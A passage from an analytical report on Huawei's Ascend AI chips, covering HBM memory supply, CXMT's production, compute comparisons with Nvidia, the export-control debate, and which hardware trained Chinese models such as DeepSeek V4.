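Smuggling may have continued by other routes. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, June 2026) reported that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3, a newer generation than most of the stockpile, through foreign offices and partners in other countries. Some intermediaries apparently ship partly assembled modules, which the rules do not treat as finished accelerators. Chinese companies can then remove the memory and package it with their own chips. But HBM was scarce worldwide by then, so memory makers could sell all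 they made without risking a violation.

Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, and calls the estimate highly speculative. It treats unusually high revenue as payment for smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte and assumes that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei. With the same packaging losses as before, about $180 million of excess revenue corresponds to 80,000 chips with 96 GB each. If buyers paid $30 per gigabyte, which is plausible for smuggled goods during a shortage, the same revenue would cover only 40,000 chips. The method also doesn't count any memory that came through other companies.

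### A chip with slower memory

Huawei announced its answer to the HBM shortage in the same month as the SemiAnalysis forecast. It said it would package the same Ascend 950 die with two kinds of its own memory. The 950PR would be for prefill and for recommendation systems, which choose what shops and video apps show their users. The 950DT would be for decode and training. Techzine's *Huawei challenges Nvidia with new AI chip technology* gives the specifications of the two memories, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0.

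| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Foreign HBM | 128 GB | 3.2 TB per second |
| 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB per second |
| 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version | 4 TB per second |

Huawei calls both of its memories HBM. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM, partly because its bandwidth is so low. A purported photograph of the 950PR also shows what look like memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM, which needs very short connections. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR and probably comes from CXMT, although it could be a custom design that fits neither category.

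The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the chip it follows. How much this matters depends on the workload. Suppose a chip runs a model with 50 billion one-byte parameters. It has to read all 50 GB to write one token for one user, which limits the 950PR to 32 tokens per second and the 950DT to 80. The arithmetic units are almost idle, because each token takes about 100 billion operations and each chip can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for 10,000 tokens.

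A chip can use more of its arithmetic capacity by processing many tokens each time it reads the model's parameters. The 950DT needs to process about 125 tokens per read to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 950PR needs about 310. This is easy in prefill, because the chip can process a prompt's tokens together and many prompts have thousands of them, so the 950PR's slower memory slows prefill very little.

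In decode, each user normally adds only one token per read. The 950PR would have to serve more than 300 users at once to use its full computing capacity. It would also have to read a separate record of each user's conversation, and users cannot share these reads. When bandwidth is the limit, the 950PR generates text at 40% of the 950DT's speed.

Patel and colleagues therefore had good reason to be skeptical of slower memory. They noted that reinforcement learning, a major source of recent progress in AI, depends on decode because it consists mostly of generating text with the model. But they seem to have assumed that one chip would have to handle both prefill and decode. They mention in the same article that Chinese companies had adopted "disaggregated serving," or running prefill and decode on different machines. This lets a company use 950PRs for prompts and save its scarcer chips for generating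 answers.

One online commenter raised this idea at the time, objecting to the forecast on the grounds that HBM is necessary for generating output but not for reading input. The commenter suggested that Huawei could build systems without HBM, though at several times the cost. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia also sells a similar chip, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which nearly matches the 950PR in bandwidth and in speed on 4-bit numbers.

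The 950PR matters less for decode than its share of chips suggests. By Epoch AI's estimates, it accounts for half of Huawei's 2026 chips but only about 31% of their combined memory bandwidth.

It also made efficient use of Chinese memory factories. According to Wang and colleagues, a CXMT wafer used for ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as one used for HBM. The 750,000 950PRs need about 96 million GB of memory. If CXMT supplies it, the same wafers would have provided less than 32 million GB of HBM, enough for at most 330,000 of the smaller 950DTs. Huawei would then have had fewer than half as many chips, though they would have been good at decode as well as prefill.

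### How much HBM China makes

According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT began in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei and built on patents, documents and engineers from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. It made its first annual profit in 2025. By the end of that year it could process about 265,000 wafers a month, but it used only about 5,000 of them for HBM. Wang and colleagues expected the HBM figure to rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

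HBM is much harder to make than ordinary DRAM because the dies are larger and have to meet stricter requirements, and stacking can crack or warp them. Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-die stacks of HBM3. Their model used assumptions rather than figures from CXMT: 35% of the dies would work and 70% of the stacking and packaging would succeed, for an overall yield of about 25%. They expected lower yields for 12-die stacks.

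CXMT also had little financial reason to hurry into HBM. A worldwide memory shortage had made ordinary DRAM very profitable, and the company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues found that its prospectus for a stock market listing does not mention HBM. They still expected CXMT to make more HBM because the government wants a domestic supply for Chinese AI chips. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that the company's profits had given it more resources to expand into HBM.

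US controls slow CXMT's expansion but do not block it. In 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that the company was not on the Entity List and had stockpiled years' worth of tools. It could still buy leading Japanese equipment for making the vertical connections that run through an HBM stack. The controls covered some of the newest machines for bonding the dies together, but older machines could do the same work more slowly at little extra cost.

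Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates to calculate that Chinese HBM would be enough for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. It assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller Chinese company whose output it put at a tenth of CXMT's. It also assumed that Huawei uses the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which probably has four stacks of eight dies. CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce these than the 12-die stacks in the 144 GB version.

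This agrees well with the September 2025 forecast when compared in gigabytes instead of chips. The 240,000 chips contain about 23 million GB. The forecast was for 2 million stacks, which is 32 million GB at the 910C's 16 GB per stack. Huawei's 75% share of that would be 24 million GB.

But SemiAnalysis supplied inputs for both figures, so the agreement mainly means that its view of CXMT had not changed much. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so wafers started after July do not count toward 2026. According to Epoch AI, these two assumptions reduce the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

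### When CXMT would reach HBM3E

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, in 2026. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and focus on HBM3E, because customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027.

The 2025 forecast came true in a limited sense. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, published on September 1, 2026, described this as risk production, an early stage in which the final specifications can still change. Two AI chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027 if the tests went well. The three leading memory makers,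 SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, were already mass-producing the next generation, HBM4.

So CXMT was about one generation behind in technology, but much further behind in volume. That distinction helps to interpret *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, a report from late November in which Downing (2026) wrote that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. This seems at first to contradict Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips, which would contain almost a million Chinese HBM stacks.

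Both could be right if "in volume" means by the standards of the leading memory makers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese factories. The memory in 240,000 chips would also be hard to notice in CXMT's accounts. At $15 per gigabyte, it would cost about $350 million, less than 1% of the $50 billion in revenue that Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to exceed in 2026.

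Epoch AI's estimate could also be too high. It depends on CXMT increasing its HBM production sixfold in a year while still struggling with yields, and CXMT's customers were only testing HBM3E in September. The 240,000 is best read as what Chinese factories could supply if the expansion went as planned. The actual number could be much lower, which Downing's report makes more likely.

### Huawei's own memory

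It is unclear who makes HiZQ 2.0, the memory in the 950DT. Downing noted that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but did not name its source. Huawei could be combining its own design with DRAM dies from CXMT, XMC or a foreign company. Wang and colleagues expected Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that would be faster than the industry standards require. The 950DT's bandwidth works out to 1 TB per second for each of its four stacks. The fastest standard HBM3E reaches about 1.2 TB per second, so HiZQ 2.0 would be hard to make for a company that has trouble making HBM3. A teardown could identify the dies, as one did for the 910C.

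Huawei is also working on a more unusual stack with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, and will present a paper on it at the ISSCC chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). At the same speed per line, it could move twice as much data as HBM4. A wider connection makes sense for Huawei because its suppliers cannot match the fastest memory.

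Huawei makes the five-layer stack by bonding whole wafers and then cutting them into dies, so it can't select only good dies for each stack. If 90% of the dies on every wafer work and the defects fall at random, 59% of the stacks will have five good layers. At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM dies, only about 0.5% would. Spare circuits could rescue some of the others, but the method needs much better wafers than CXMT is thought to produce. Even if a conference paper shows that a design works, a factory may not be able to make it in quantity.

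Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will need more of this scarce memory. The company plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The release date is three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned, as Peddie reported. Each 960DT will have three times as much memory as the smaller 950DT, so making the same number of chips would take three times as much HBM.

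## How far behind Huawei's chips and total output are

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips of 2026 provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's 5.9 million AI chips, because Nvidia has about four times as many chips and its average chip does nearly seven times as much arithmetic.

### Comparing single chips

In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, as measured by total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the US export rules. It forecast that they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

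Nine months later, Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950. The B300 can do 13.5 petaflops on 4-bit numbers (one petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second) and the 950 can do 2, a ratio of 6.75. Their TPPs are 54,000 and 8,000, which is the same ratio.

The gap seems to have widened as CFR predicted, but mainly because Huawei's new chip is weaker than its old one. CFR's "five times" refers to the 910C. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) that 384 of these chips together deliver up to 300 petaflops. That works out to 0.78 petaflops each on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 12,500. The B300 is therefore about 4.3 times as powerful as the 910C and 6.75 times as powerful as the 910C's successor.

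The 950's TPP is 36% lower than the 910C's because its two logic dies have 40% less area. Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield. According to Epoch AI, it also used some of the remaining area for circuits that make the chip easier to program, which left less for arithmetic.

The 950 is still faster than the 910C for many jobs. Huawei's product page for a 64-chip cabinet lists speeds that work out to 0.49 petaflops per 950DT on 16-bit numbers, 0.92 on 8-bit and 1.78 on 4-bit. The 910C does not natively support the short floating-point formats, so it stays at 0.78. The 950DT is therefore 38% slower than the 910C at 16 bits, 18% faster at 8 bits and more than twice as fast at 4 bits. TPP does not reflect this gain because it weights operations on shorter numbers proportionally less.

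### How the 2027 forecast depends on Nvidia's schedule

Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, close to CFR's figure, but that depends on which chips the two companies are selling then. Nvidia planned to ship its Rubin generation from late 2026, followed by a larger version, Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI's figures imply about 35 petaflops for Rubin at 4 bits, and it expects Rubin Ultra to be between one and two times as fast. Huawei's Ascend 960 should reach 4 petaflops.

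| Nvidia chip | Huawei chip | Petaflops at 4 bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 950 | 13.5 and 2 | 6.75 |
| Rubin | 950 | About 35 and 2 | 17.5 |
| Rubin | 960 | About 35 and 4 | About 9 |
| Rubin Ultra, top of Epoch AI's range | 960 | About 70 and 4 | 17.5 |
| Rubin Ultra, Epoch AI's median | 960 | 38 and 4 | 9.5 |

Two pairs of chips give a ratio of 17.5, but neither is likely to be the right comparison for most of 2027. Huawei has brought the 960DT forward to the first quarter of that year, while the denser Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028. If both schedules hold, the comparison between Rubin and the 950 will apply only briefly, and the ratio for the rest of 2027 will be about 9, roughly half of what CFR forecast.

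Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, predicted an even larger gap, 26-fold, for the third quarter of 2027. He made the forecast in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from around the end of September 2025, using the same two companies' roadmaps as CFR.

A weaker Rubin Ultra would also keep the ratio lower in 2028. Nvidia first planned to give the chip 1 TB of memory, but according to Epoch AI it is now considering as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce and expensive. The same shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make.

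The lag in years changes less than the ratio does. The Ascend 960 should do 2 petaflops at 8 bits, matching Nvidia's H100 from 2022. McGuire expected Huawei to reach that level in late 2027, five years after Nvidia. With the new date, the lag would be a little over four years. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024, again a lag of about four years.

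### What Huawei promised and what it delivered

Huawei published few dates for its AI chips before September 2025, when Xu gave a three-year plan with specifications. By December 2026, several of the plan's deadlines had arrived.

The plan also covered SuperPoDs, Huawei's name for groups of cabinets whose chips share one very fast network and can work like a single computer. In the next table, an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, and system speeds are for calculations with 8-bit numbers.

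| Product | Plan in September 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | In mass production that quarter |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026, with 144 GB of memory and 2 TB/s links | First cluster running in mid-November. Huawei's cabinet uses chips with 96 GB and 1.68 TB/s links |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Fourth quarter of 2026, up to 8,192 chips and 8 exaflops | In commercial use by September, with up to 1,024 chips and about 1 exaflop |
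| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027, with twice the 950's memory and bandwidth | 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 with slightly more bandwidth than planned, 960PR in the third |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Fourth quarter of 2027, up to 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops | A version called the 960E, shown in September 2026, has up to 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops |

Huawei met or beat its dates but reduced the size of its systems. Its product page lists a limit of 1,024 chips, and Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) also gives 1,024 as the existing maximum. In September, Epoch AI still listed an 8,192-chip system for the fourth quarter.

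TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that Huawei itself announced the commercial use. That announcement is a little hard to reconcile with news that the first 950DT cluster started running two months later. The early systems may have used other versions of the chip or been too small to count as a cluster.

The 960E has a planned speed of 8 exaflops, the same as Xu had promised for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026. Huawei will therefore reach that speed at least a quarter late, with half as many chips, each twice as fast. It may still build the 15,488-chip version.

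The new system's main innovation is its wiring. Its optical parts sit a few centimeters from the processors and convert electrical signals to light, so the signals travel a shorter distance through copper, which weakens them. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 of these parts replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and cut power use by more than 550 kilowatts. The company says customers can connect several SuperPoDs into a cluster of up to a million chips. At 2026 production rates, a cluster of that size would use eight months of Huawei's entire output.

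### Total computing power

In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 adds up as follows:

- 1.07 million Ascend 950s × about 0.505 = 540,000
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs × about 0.79 = 340,000
- Total for Huawei: about 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output at 23 million on the same scale, so Huawei's share is 3.8%. The share is at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges. All these totals are model estimates. If every 950 runs at the 0.92 petaflops listed on Huawei's product page instead of the 1 petaflop in the roadmap, Huawei's total falls to about 840,000.

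The older 910C makes up 29% of the units but 39% of the computing power, and Huawei builds it with stockpiled foreign memory. As 950s replace 910Cs, computing power grows more slowly than the number of chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei produced about 650,000 910Cs and 150,000 910Bs in 2025, which comes to roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents. By that estimate, Huawei's computing output grew by about half in 2026 while its unit count nearly doubled.

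CFR had offered two scenarios for 2026, both split equally between 910Cs and 950s. Its median case of one million chips would provide about 650,000 H100-equivalents, and its high case of two million would provide about 1.3 million. Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two. CFR called the high case very aggressive and said it would give Huawei 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI finds about the same share with a quarter fewer Huawei chips because CFR used a higher total for Nvidia. CFR assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips, and its percentages imply that these would provide about 32 million H100-equivalents.

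For 2027, CFR expected Huawei's share to fall to 1% in the median case and 2% in the high case. Epoch AI bases its longer projections on memory supply, starting from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will be using 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of this memory shrinks from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers grow, and that Nvidia gets 44% of the world's HBM supply. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

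The reason for the gap changes between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times in total computing power. By 2028 the memory advantage shrinks to 11 times and the arithmetic advantage grows to about 9 times, for a gap of about 100 times. More memory alone would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than in 2026.

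The 1% figure leaves out smuggled HBM and every chip with slower memory, so it is not a forecast of everything Huawei will make. The same exclusions applied to 2026 would leave 240,000 chips, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents, which is a seventh of Epoch AI's full estimate. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap of further chips with slower memory, but Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) confirms that a 960PR is coming. If that chip uses cheaper memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei's total could be several times the projection and still be a small fraction of Nvidia's.

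Epoch AI considered two optimistic scenarios for Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach 11% of Nvidia's output. For 2030, Epoch AI assumed that China would process 2 million memory wafers a month, well above one estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

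The disagreement about chip performance in 2027 makes little difference to the conclusion about total output. Assuming a 26-fold performance gap, McGuire calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips that year to equal Nvidia. With a 9-fold gap, it would need nearly 70 million, which is still more than 40 times its estimated output in 2026.

### Whether these ratios are the right ones

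Ascend chips look worst on arithmetic speed. The gap is only a factor of two in memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model writes its answers. The B300 moves 8 TB per second to and from memory, and the 950DT moves 4. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

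This comparison makes Huawei's output as a whole look better than it is, because the 950DT accounts for only about a fifth of its 2026 chips. The 950DT's price is also a guess. But Huawei's long-term position also looks better on bandwidth than on arithmetic. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects the total bandwidth Huawei ships to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, about three times the equivalent percentage for arithmetic.

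Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Xu has acknowledged that a single Ascend chip and its software lag behind Nvidia's, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, but he is confident that Huawei can compete with whole systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. Measured by TPP, the Huawei system is about 20% more powerful than an NVL72 full of B300s.

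The network matters as much as the total. Nvidia's chips exchange data at 0.9 TB per second within a rack but at only 0.1 TB per second between racks. In Huawei's CloudMatrix, any of the 384 chips can exchange data with any other at 0.4 TB per second. Huawei's system may therefore be better suited to jobs that keep several hundred chips exchanging data. One example is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized parts. Spreading these parts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store, and the messages between chips are very short, so slower links do less harm.

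Huawei cannot sustain the advertised link speed between chips at every system size. Its SuperPoD design links 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups through another layer of switches. Traffic between distant chips shares those switches and can become congested. The advertised speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and Huawei has not published how much data gets through when all the chips send at once. Nor has it said why the SuperPoD it now sells stops at 1,024 chips, the largest size that does not need the last layer of switches.

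In the 2025 keynote, Xu said the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack and would remain the world's most powerful for years. With an eighth of the planned chips, it has less computing power than one Rubin rack.

Comparing one Huawei system with one Nvidia rack is not very informative. Peddie noted in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* that the full Huawei system would need 160 cabinets to provide 16 exaflops at 4 bits, while Nvidia would provide 18 with five racks. Huawei's hardware is also less power-efficient. Its 64-chip cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts and does 114 petaflops at 4 bits. An NVL72 with B300s does about 970 petaflops and draws far less than the 850 kilowatts it would need at Huawei's efficiency. In China, the extra power use is mainly a matter of cost, since the country has plenty of electricity.

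In response to the argument about systems, McGuire told ChinaTalk that US government analysts had always assumed Huawei could combine its chips without any loss, and that the important number was how many systems it could fill. Large systems can make up for weak chips in a particular data center, but they don't add to Huawei's total computing power. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems with 910Cs, up from 300 a year earlier. If all of them are full, they contain some 384,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

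### Software

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA programming software, first came out in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind. A test by DeepSeek's researchers suggests how much this reduces performance. According to CFR, they found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 79% based on their specifications. If every Ascend chip fell short by that much, Huawei's 2026 output would drop from 3.8% to 2.9% of Nvidia's. The test covered only the 910C, so the result may not apply to the 950.

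Huawei has tried to get outsiders to help improve its software. In 2025 it promised to release most of CANN as open source by the end of the year and to open the interfaces to the rest. By September 2026 Huawei said that CANN was open source and that outside developers were contributing to it. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 supports the style of programming that CUDA uses. Nvidia improved its software over many years by fixing the problems that leading AI companies ran into, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now help Huawei do the same. It says this process is only just beginning and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

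### Market share and Huang's "nanoseconds"

Huawei's position looks much stronger inside China. IDC estimates that Chinese companies had nearly half of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and that Huawei had about half of that share. Other domestic suppliers include Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon. Brookings, a Washington think tank, goes further, arguing that the United States is now out of the Chinese market.

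These shares count cards, so a 910B counts the same as an Nvidia chip several times as fast. They also come from a market where Washington has banned the best foreign chips and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying some of the permitted ones. A growing share in such a market is good evidence that Chinese chips are usable and that their makers are earning money from them, but it is little evidence of whether buyers would choose them freely.

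In September 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States, a figure of speech meaning that China was close enough to take seriously as a rival. According to ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, Huang was making fun of people who thought China could never build AI chips, could not manufacture, or was years behind.

Huang's remark was wrong about chip performance by three or four years, and Schneider and McGuire both called it false. Huang had a reason to exaggerate, since he wanted permission to sell in China. McGuire pointed out that Washington had strengthened this incentive by allowing sales of chips only slightly better than China's best, so a company could get to sell better chips by praising its Chinese competitors. McGuire was not neutral either, because he had helped to run the policy Huang was attacking, but the published specifications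 support him on performance. Huang's remark was more defensible about manufacturing, since less than a year later Huawei was probably making chips at almost twice the 2025 rate.

### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Huang's warning is part of a broader argument that export controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. This is plausible, because factories raise their yields by processing wafers and software improves when customers report problems. Chinese companies with free access to Nvidia's chips have little reason to use worse ones while Huawei catches up. A ban removes that choice, which gives Huawei the customers it needs to improve. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy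 That Is Backfiring on America* adds that Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design their products for domestic ones.

Huawei's purchases are some of the best evidence for this view. When it found a way around its 2020 cutoff from TSMC, it bought more than 2 million dies there instead of relying on SMIC. After losing that option, it turned to SMIC, whose advanced capacity has since grown several times over. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, a prediction that CSIS thought worth taking seriously.

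Opponents reply that China would have done much of this anyway. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that Beijing identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and that it buys American chips while developing its own. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Chinese chips without US export controls, as it did when it refused to let Chinese companies import the H20 after the United States had agreed to sell it. CFR considers this refusal a negotiating tactic, but it protected Huawei's market just as an American ban would have.

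The history of the Ascend line also shows how the controls hurt Huawei. According to McGuire, Huawei's first large AI chip, which TSMC made in 2019, was on paper the most powerful in the world. Seven years later, Huawei's newest chip has half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022. The controls may well have brought SMIC more business and experience while making Huawei's products less competitive, so people who say that the controls "worked" or "backfired" are often talking about different companies.

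Whether Huawei lacks customers or parts matters for current policy. In 2026 it could not meet demand because it lacked parts, mainly memory. More guaranteed customers would therefore have done little to raise its output that year, and American competition would probably not have reduced it much. Nvidia sales could have had a much larger effect on China's computing power. CFR considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in a year, which would provide about 3.4 times the computing power of Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026. Customers could matter more to Huawei toward 2030, if Chinese memory becomes plentiful enough for it to have chips left to sell.

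The argument that export controls speed up China's progress applies much better to finished chips than to the machines that make them. Banning Nvidia's chips sends orders to SMIC, but SMIC has a harder time filling them if it can't buy EUV machines. ITIF (2025), which believes that broad chip bans are hastening China's rise, still supports the joint restrictions on advanced lithography.

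## What Chinese models were trained on, and how far they trail

Huawei's newest chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese AI models have been only months behind American ones. Chinese developers do not have to use Chinese chips, and the models whose training is best documented were trained on Nvidia hardware. Huawei's chips have been used more for running finished models than for training them, and news reports have sometimes confused the two.

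### What DeepSeek used

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company owned by a hedge fund, gave an unusually exact account of how it trained V3, released in December 2024. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's paper reported 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, the slowed H100s that Nvidia made for China. Tom's Hardware puts the cluster at 2,048 chips, so training took about 57 days. The chip-hour total covers only the final successful run, not the experiments before it.

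If DeepSeek had trained V3 on H100s, it would have had a reason to lie about it, since nobody could legally sell them in China. But many of V3's new techniques work around slow links between chips, the H800's main weakness. CSIS considers this strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, though the company might also have owned other chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had at least 10,000 H100s, and some Chinese media reported that it used H100s for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

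The evidence on which chips were used to train V4, released in April 2026, is much less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware also described it that way. But according to aiproem's *Part 2*, DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it had used, and Huawei claimed only that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of two versions. Before the release, an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

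*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own paper, explains how the company's code for the "backward pass" divides work among "SMs," or streaming multiprocessors, which are the processing units of an Nvidia chip. The backward pass works out how to adjust each of a model's parameters and is used only during training, so DeepSeek wrote at least some of its training code for Nvidia chips.

The paper mentions Ascend when it describes a way of overlapping communication with calculation. DeepSeek tested this method on both companies' chips and found it sped up ordinary inference (running a finished model) by 50% to 73%. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had finished adapting V4 for inference on Ascend. The reports of training on Ascend may have started with a misunderstanding of this work.

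Huawei's narrower claim about V4-Flash is easier to believe, partly because the model took relatively little computation to train. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which required about 2.5 trillion trillion operations. That is less than V3 needed and about a quarter of the total for the larger V4-Pro.

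| Model | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4, according to Epoch AI | 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0, according to Epoch AI | Nvidia chips. Unconfirmed reports say H100s |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | About 2.5, from the formula above | Undisclosed by DeepSeek. Huawei claims a part for Ascend |
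| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | About 9.7, from the formula above | Undisclosed by DeepSeek. Outside accounts conflict |

### Qwen, Kimi and GLM

The other leading Chinese model families are Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Epoch AI records their release dates and their scores on an index of general ability, and estimates their training compute, but does not record which chips they were trained on. The next table includes two American models for comparison.

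| Model | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66, a speculative estimate | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15, a speculative estimate | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | No estimate | 153.5 |
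| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | No estimate | 146.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | No estimate | 149.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max, preview | April 2026 | No estimate | 150.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | No estimate | 151.6 |

Moonshot followed these with the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October it announced K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of K3 with further training.

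Some accounts say that Z.ai trained GLM models on Huawei chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute that adapted V4 on Ascend hardware, offers slight evidence against this for GLM-5. It lists the GLM-5 paper, along with one on Kimi, among work closely tied to training systems built for Nvidia's or Google's chips. But this is a passing remark about the later stages of training, and the team had an interest in presenting its own work as new.

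### Attempts to train on Ascend

Training demands much more of hardware than inference does. Thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, exchanging results after every update to the model, and one faulty chip or piece of software can stop them all. A finished model can run on a small group of chips, and if one group fails, other groups can keep answering requests.

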